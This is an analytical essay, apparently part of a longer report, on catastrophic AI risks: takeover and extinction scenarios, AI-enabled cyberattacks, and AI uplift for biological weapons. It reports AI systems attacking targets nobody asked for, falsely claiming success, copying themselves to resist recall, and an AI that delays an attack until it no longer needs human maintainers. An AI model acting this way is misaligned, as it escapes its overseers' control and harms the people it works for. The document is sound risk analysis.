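Vermeer's team identified four requirements, and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It can keep operating without human maintainers.
4. It can persuade or deceive people, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.

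Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. But he says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

The third requirement gives people some protection at present. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, and people supply both. An AI that killed the staff of the world's power stations would soon lose its own power supply. Instrumental convergence therefore gives an AI with almost any long-term goal a reason to keep its maintainers alive. That reason disappears once robots can mine, manufacture and make repairs without human help, and an AI that understood this might wait until then to attack.

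### After people lose power

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND the following month. It asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods Vermeer's team had considered. In its view, the team was trying to predict the plans of something far smarter than its members.

The argument has some merit, since a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to say which moves it will play. But that confidence comes from Stockfish's record over countless games, and there is no comparable record for an AI trying to exterminate a species. Believers in the danger also struggle to say how it would happen. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses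 the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". A superintelligence might well find a fourth method, but nobody can check that claim without a description of the method. The Observatory doesn't really need a fourth method, because RAND's climate route is already physically feasible.

The Observatory's better objection is that Vermeer's team had the order of events wrong. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They kill enough people to make further resistance seem pointless, and then they rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control in this way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, without needing a single attack that reached every island.

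The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the part of this argument that says control makes killing far easier. The occupation lasted only five years, and in that time the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. They relied on Dutch officials and police to register and round up many of the victims, which they could not have done before the Dutch surrender.

The reply assumes that an AI has already taken over. That is reasonable when the question is what happens after a takeover, but it leaves a gap when the reply is used as an objection to RAND's overall conclusion. Rotterdam shows that a conqueror with an army and an air force needn't kill many people, but it doesn't show how an AI would acquire the equivalent of an army. The phrase "loss of control" makes this gap easy to miss. People could lose control of a dangerous AI, in the sense that it runs on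 hidden servers and nobody can delete it, while they still control their governments, factories and armed forces.

RAND's analysis has the opposite weakness, because most of the obstacles it describes depend on people who can still resist. Monitors look for banned chemicals, officers guard nuclear weapons, and frightened communities isolate themselves. If an AI already governed the world, it would have no independent inspectors to deceive, and it could spend a century finding the last isolated villages.

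Vermeer's later work suggests that resistance could be difficult even before that point. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was a reliable solution and all risked catastrophic collateral damage. Another RAND paper is more optimistic that engineers can design "practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* examines that optimism critically.

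RAND and the Observatory are therefore mostly describing different stages. While people still run the world, an AI has to meet all four of RAND's requirements, and extinction looks very hard. After a complete takeover, it already controls the physical systems, has nobody to hide from and has time to replace its human maintainers. The remaining requirement is an objective of causing extinction, and unlimited time makes extinction possible without giving the AI that objective.

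### Extinction as a side effect

An AI outside human control might kill everyone without wanting people dead. In the early twentieth century, San Francisco spread over the coastal dunes where the Xerces blue butterfly lived, and by the early 1940s the butterfly was extinct. The builders had nothing against the butterfly; they wanted to build houses on the dunes. *But why would the AI kill us?* applies the same reasoning to an AI that is truly indifferent to people, and concludes that it would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth.

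If an AI outside human control kept adding mines, power plants and factories, this industrial growth might strip the land of living things or produce enough heat to boil the oceans. This contradicts RAND's finding that extinction isn't plausible unless someone intends it, but it is consistent with RAND's physical analysis. Vermeer's team said that heating the planet to lethal temperatures couldn't be unintentional because it would require hiding the work from people. An AI that had already taken over wouldn't have to hide the work, so it could make the planet uninhabitable without intending to.

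One reason the AI might still spare people is that they are useful to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned and overwhelmingly strong, but denies that this guarantees catastrophe. It considers an AI that humans can still punish, then one that competes with rivals for what humans produce, and then one with no rivals. The worst case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity, like a farmer who is selling up tomorrow and so has no stake in the cow's future milk. Usefulness also offers little protection if machines can do every human job better and more cheaply, because people would then produce very little that the AI would lose by killing them.

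The other reason is that the AI might care slightly about people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expects to spread through the galaxies would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources by waiting that long. Even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore be enough for it to accept the delay, though people might survive only in shelters on a ruined planet.

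Greenblatt puts the chance of at least this much motivation at about 85 percent. It might come from the AI's own values, or from a hope of reward from other powerful beings, such as aliens it might meet later. There is then about a 20 percent chance that the motivation isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient, or because several AIs are racing each other and none can afford the delay. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives about 70 percent for a weak preference that exists and works. After some adjustments, he reaches these rough chances of extinction, given a takeover:

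| Cause of extinction | Chance |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Killing people in order to take or keep power | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| Total, as Greenblatt rounds it | about 25% |

In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die. The average share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half. He calls these "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and every input is a guess. The numbers are useful mainly for seeing which guess affects the result most.

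In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers criticized that guess of 85 percent. One compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and so buys only peaches instead of spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. An AI that cared a little about the Earth might likewise always prefer the extra galaxy it could get by sacrificing it, since a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by caring a little he means being willing to give up a little, which is common in humans. Most people wouldn't wipe out an alien species for its belongings if they would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. The critic thought this was true of humans but probably wouldn't hold for AIs trained through rewards.

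Current models give Greenblatt's argument some support, because they seem to absorb humanlike motivations from their training text. But his argument depends on those motivations surviving in an AI that has just overthrown humanity. Another reader thought this unlikely, because training that worked well enough to make the AI care about people would probably also have prevented the takeover. That reader put the chance of the AI caring even slightly, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction the normal result of a takeover. The objection is strong but not conclusive, since many human conquerors have wanted power without wanting their subjects dead.

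### Survival without power

If Greenblatt is roughly right, most takeovers would leave some people alive, which affects how to interpret the "p(doom)" figures that people in the industry quote. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Elon Musk has put his figure at around 20 percent. If he means a takeover, Greenblatt's ratio implies a 5 percent chance of extinction. If he means extinction by takeover, it implies an 80 percent chance of takeover.

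Whether a takeover would kill everyone changes much less about what people should try to prevent. A takeover that killed nobody could still be an existential catastrophe, and preventing takeover would prevent both that and the extinction that might follow one. Greenblatt thinks people probably shouldn't act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 percent rather than 90 percent. Bunkers and remote colonies would help only with extinction. Someone on a distant island might escape a plague, but would have no more say than anyone else in a world governed by AI systems.

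Disempowerment could also lead to extinction later, because people would survive only as long as the AI, or whatever replaced it, allowed them to. If the chance of a fatal change in its behaviour were one in a thousand each year, the total risk would be about 26 percent over 300 years and about 63 percent over 1,000 years.

But the claim that people would *never* regain power needs its own evidence. Extinction is permanent by definition, whereas every human tyranny so far either has ended or is still young. Rulers die, and their soldiers change sides. An AI needn't age and might not need human soldiers, so its rule could plausibly last much longer, but rival AIs or its own malfunctions might still end it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require an argument that people would have no realistic way to regain power. They don't consider it enough to show that people have handed many decisions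 to machines, because people may still be able to take those decisions back.

That kind of handover could still lead to permanent disempowerment without any takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises work by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who describe several parts of society each drifting away from human influence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly contrasts a single decisive event with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a crisis causes irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than the decisive kind, as The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports, but she also says the hypothesis needs more support. RAND's findings offer little reassurance about a gradual loss of power, because Vermeer's team identified obstacles to killing people, and this process doesn't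 require anyone to die.

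## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the limits of their damage

Unlike an AI takeover, AI-enabled hacking already happens, and researchers can measure much of it. Its worst case is also easier to estimate, because people have decades of experience with computer failures and attacks.

### What used to be scarce

An attacker might break into a company by finding a flaw in its software and writing an *exploit* (code that uses the flaw to gain access or do damage), then move through its network to steal data or shut down machines. Many criminals instead get in by logging in with stolen passwords.

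Automated tools for finding flaws have existed for decades, but few people could turn a flaw into a working exploit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes this gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it as something that has always slowed attackers. Each intrusion could also occupy skilled people for days, so a gang could attack only as many companies as it had hackers for. AI reduces the labour needed for all of this work, but the most abrupt change has been in writing exploits.

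### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain why in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

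Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In October it began offering its most capable models to vetted security professionals.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The Institute also builds simulated company networks and counts how often a model takes one over from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Results improved quickly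 over the rest of the year:

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger security) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The later Mythos results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last row matters most because, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the designers of Zero Energy had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network,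 a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking.

Real systems are harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. The safeguards on public models also stop many attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. About one in twelve still gets through, so OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

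Withholding a model delays the spread of its hacking ability for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal ability would have appeared between August and November 2026.

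### Attacks outside the laboratory

Companies that sell AI models publish some of the best evidence of criminal use, because they can see what customers ask for. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and extort money from them. That November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

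In September 2026, Google and Anthropic described several new cases of criminals and state hackers using groups of agents to automate their attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Some attackers had switched to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. Company reports therefore miss some of this activity, because nobody monitors a model that runs on a criminal's own computers.

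Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which hears from victims, reported on 24 November a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise partly to cheap open models and freely available hacking software, and said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. So far, then, criminals have mainly used AI to attack more organisations, more quickly and cheaply, through known weaknesses. The NCSC's evidence doesn't show criminals finding unknown flaws on the scale that Mythos Preview did.

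### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the *offence–defence balance*. The answer can change several times during the life of a single software flaw. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls.

When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD added code for these reports in 1998. The code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, so an attacker could send a report with an invalid starting point. The numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around like a car's odometer, so a starting point far enough away counted as both before the gap and after the newest data. The code then deleted the only entry in its list and tried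 to attach a new entry to it, which crashed the machine because there was nothing left to attach to.

Carlini's team ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and one run found a flaw that nobody had noticed for 27 years. Because Anthropic found the flaw first, it could tell OpenBSD's maintainers, who fixed it. A criminal with the same model and $20,000 could have kept the flaw secret and used it to crash firewalls around the world.

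A patch protects only the machines that install it, and it reveals the flaw to everyone else. Mythos Preview could write an exploit by itself from only the public record of a flaw and its fix. One exploit that gave complete control of a Linux machine took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks for each flaw. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after their release. If the time attackers need to write an exploit falls from 14 days to one, the hospital's exposure grows from 16 days to 29.

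In September, David Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If an attacker's agent accidentally crashes a server, the attacker can move on to the next victim, but a hospital whose defensive agent does the same has caused its own outage.

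In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig's view that defenders must now spend more on AI to find flaws than attackers will spend to exploit them. Defenders can share this cost, because one fix by a software maker protects every customer who installs it. Otherwise, rich criminals could beat poor hospitals indefinitely. Defenders can also examine code before anyone uses it. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as earlier bug-finding tools did, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

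Defenders can sometimes go further and prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. For example, a machine-checked proof can show that a program never crashes with a memory error, the kind of mistake behind the OpenBSD flaw. Such proofs have been rare because they take so much expert work. Verifying one operating system kernel took 20 person-years. A model that can write both code and proofs could greatly reduce that work, since a computer can check each proof automatically. However, a proof covers only the properties it was written to establish, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

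AI could make new software much safer while making old equipment more dangerous to keep. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The greatest danger is to equipment that these patches never reach. Schools, hospitals and water works can take years to update their software, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, and makers eventually stop issuing updates for old devices. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

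### The botnet warning

Criminals also build *botnets* from neglected devices. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by an attacker, who often uses them to flood a website with traffic until it fails. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

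In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He had in mind a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and this was one of his reasons for proposing that companies slow down.

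Many security researchers found the prediction implausible. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said such scenarios leave out the steps between concept and reality. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said a hijacked camera costs almost nothing to run, whereas an AI agent needs expensive computing. Companies can cut off agents that use commercial models, and attackers who use open models still have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that very few places in the world could host the most capable models.

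The need for powerful computers may limit AI agents less than it appears to. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, thinks an AI could rent computers from a cloud company or steal access to them. The agents also wouldn't need to put a full model on every hijacked device. A few copies in data centres could direct millions of cameras and routers that run only simple malware. Defenders could still disable such a botnet, but they would have to find every data centre running a copy.

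An attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without taking over the whole internet. In 2024 a faulty update from one security firm, CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. Amodei's figure is still very high by past standards. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worst computer worms of 2017, together caused more than $14 billion in damage. Even $200 billion would be about fourteen times that, though less than half of the roughly $500 billion that Anthropic estimates cybercrime costs each year. The critics make a good case against a total takeover within a year, but a weaker one against damage on the scale Amodei describes.

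### Military cyber agents

A government might build such a weapon on purpose. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers have underestimated this danger. AI safety researchers have concentrated on superintelligence and say little about how it would do harm, while military ethicists have concentrated on killer robots, which stop when they run out of fuel or ammunition. A cyber agent that plans and carries out its own attacks has no such limit, and it needn't be superintelligent.

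Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why these agents could be catastrophic. The first is that states would aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening civilians gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. The second reason is that rivalry would push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

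The second reason is that an agent could copy itself, spreading parts of its model across computers in many countries and replacing any that defenders removed. To be sure of stopping it, defenders would have to find every copy, which might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. So a government that lost control of its own weapon might be unable to recall it.

They consider three objections:

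- *Autonomous agents are too fragile.* Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow clear rules, which makes them easier to navigate than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without any ability to adapt.
- *Large models are too conspicuous.* In several past breaches, they answer, thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. An agent could also install its full model only on powerful idle machines.
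- *Governments could ban them.* Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, and code spreads more easily than uranium. Hackers have already leaked secret tools from the US National Security Agency.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought agents were weakest at deciding for themselves what to do inside a messy real network. The Zero Energy results show that this weakness has shrunk, though not yet against active defenders. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running one model across scattered, unreliable computers is still slow and difficult, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

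Dubber and Lazar make a better case that an agent could persist than that it could cause mass death. They use a definition of catastrophe that starts at the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. The worms they cite caused enormous financial losses but nothing like that many deaths. To kill that many people, an agent would have to keep essential services down for a long time, and people have several ways to restore them.

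### What limits the damage

The simplest protection is to install updates. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck in May 2017, but many British hospitals hadn't installed it. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts and forced hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

Backups help an organisation recover from an attack it failed to stop, and any organisation can keep a copy offline, where the attack is unlikely to reach it. NotPetya wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to its network. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut happened to have taken it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network within about ten days.

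Manual operation can restore a service before anyone repairs the computers. In December 2015 hackers switched off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. *Segmentation*, dividing a network into parts with strict controls between them, limits how far an attack can spread. With good segmentation, an intruder in a water company's office computers can't reach its pumps. Dubber and Lazar recommend both measures and note that the advice is old. Many operators still haven't followed it, because of the cost or because they trust their outer defences too much.

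A persistent AI agent would strain these protections. Ukraine's engineers faced one attack, and they still knew how to run the grid by hand. An agent that kept returning could undo repairs, and a utility that has automated its substations may no longer have enough people trained to run them by hand.

The worst credible outcome differs by sector. In finance, attackers could stop payments for days or, worse, corrupt account records unnoticed until the backups were wrong too. Authorities could close markets while banks compared their records, so the harm would be mostly economic. Hospitals that lose their computers cancel operations, turn ambulances away and work on paper, and some patients die who would otherwise have lived. If attackers disabled many hospitals at once, hundreds or thousands of patients could die.

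A long blackout would be the deadliest result of a cyberattack, because water, heating, hospitals and payments all depend on electricity. It could last for months if attackers destroyed large transformers, which are slow to replace. Hurricane Maria, which knocked out Puerto Rico's entire grid in September 2017, gives some idea of the toll. Full repairs took almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the five months after the storm, or about 0.09 percent of the population. The same rate across the whole United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. This is only a rough guide, because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, which a cyberattack wouldn't do, and Puerto Rico received outside help that a whole country without power might not.

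Even at ten times that rate, more than 99 percent of Americans would survive. A cyberattack kills people mainly by cutting off services, so it does the least harm to those who can manage without them, and the deaths stop once the services return.

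## AI-enabled biological weapons and the limits of their damage

A contagious disease can keep killing long after the police catch the person who released it, so a biological weapon could do far more harm than a cyberattack, but it is much harder to make than malware. After AI's effect on hacking became clear in 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow". Researchers have few real attacks to study, so they must judge the risk mainly from exams, trials and history.

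### What an attacker needs

A biological attacker has to want to cause mass harm, know what to make and how, obtain the materials, have the laboratory skill to make it, and release it in a way that infects people. AI helps most with knowledge. It can explain a scientific paper, connect results from different fields and suggest why an experiment failed. It can also help someone plan, but a chatbot can't do the laboratory work, and a company that sells synthetic DNA may refuse a suspicious order.

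An attack fails if any step fails. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with the intent has a one-in-ten chance at each of the other four steps. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. If AI made the knowledge step certain, the chance would rise tenfold, to one in 1,000. That is still low for any one person, so the danger also depends on how many people try.

Sceptics emphasise laboratory skill most, and much of that skill is *tacit knowledge*. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines this as skill and insight that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from personal experience or muscle memory. An everyday example is knowing by touch when bread dough is ready.

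The most usually cited historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own laboratories and scientifically trained members. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody died, partly because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

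Aum's failure is weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier than people often assume, because the cult used the wrong strain for lack of book knowledge, and a good chatbot might have pointed out the mistake. Its trouble growing and spraying bacteria looks more like a lack of practical skill.

Jia and colleagues, at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, also object to treating all laboratory skill as one barrier. A beginner can learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid within days under supervision, or weeks alone, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

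Some people already have the advanced skills. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

### Plans and exams

In 2024 RAND published the best-known early study of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning one, some with only the internet and others also with one of two chatbots. Expert judges found no significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot, and considered the plans generally unworkable. The chatbots dated from 2023 and often refused to help, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

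A year later Anthropic ran a similar trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high, although its plans still contained serious mistakes.

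The Virology Capabilities Test, also from 2025, consists of practical problems from virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent and, according to METR (2026), beat 94 percent of the experts. By September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58 percent. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

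An exam for AI also doesn't show whether a person could use the AI's knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based problems. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have exaggerated the novices' advantage. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

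The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect, reporting in December 2025 that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet.

### Novices in the laboratory

Writing a plan is still very different from carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which employees who had never done laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a particular molecule. The pilot had only about ten participants, so it could detect only a very large effect.

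*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They did tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off.

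Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but that gap could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

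Forecasters had overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI.

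So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The trial's tasks were also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to build a laboratory, buy materials or combine the tasks into one project.

### Why high scores didn't carry over

Experts write exam questions precisely and include the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details those are, or recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often scored higher than novices using it, even though every task was on a computer. The novices therefore missed some of what the models could do, even without any laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI, and both groups rated YouTube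 as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. An AI that gives correct advice 90 percent of the time will do very well in an exam. But a novice who relies on it for 20 steps, and never catches a mistake, has only about a 12 percent chance of getting correct advice on all of them.

Hong and colleagues' results seemed at first to show that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task.

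*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. Many had requested extra pieces as well and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 in 56 (21 percent). The 29 may have been the most able participants, which would make 41 percent too high for novices in general. Still, the chatbots had often given bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

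Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift, though perhaps not much more, since better advice would not prevent the hands-on failures. Even so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do today.

### Precautions without proof

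Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because, according to its *System card* (2025), it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which is reasonable because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists, whereas missing a real danger could lead to a pandemic.

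Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards, which pass questions on some risky topics to a less capable model, sometimes catch harmless requests. By August the company had cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work such as virology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Vetted biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These measures do not restrain someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

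Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophe. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed it. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

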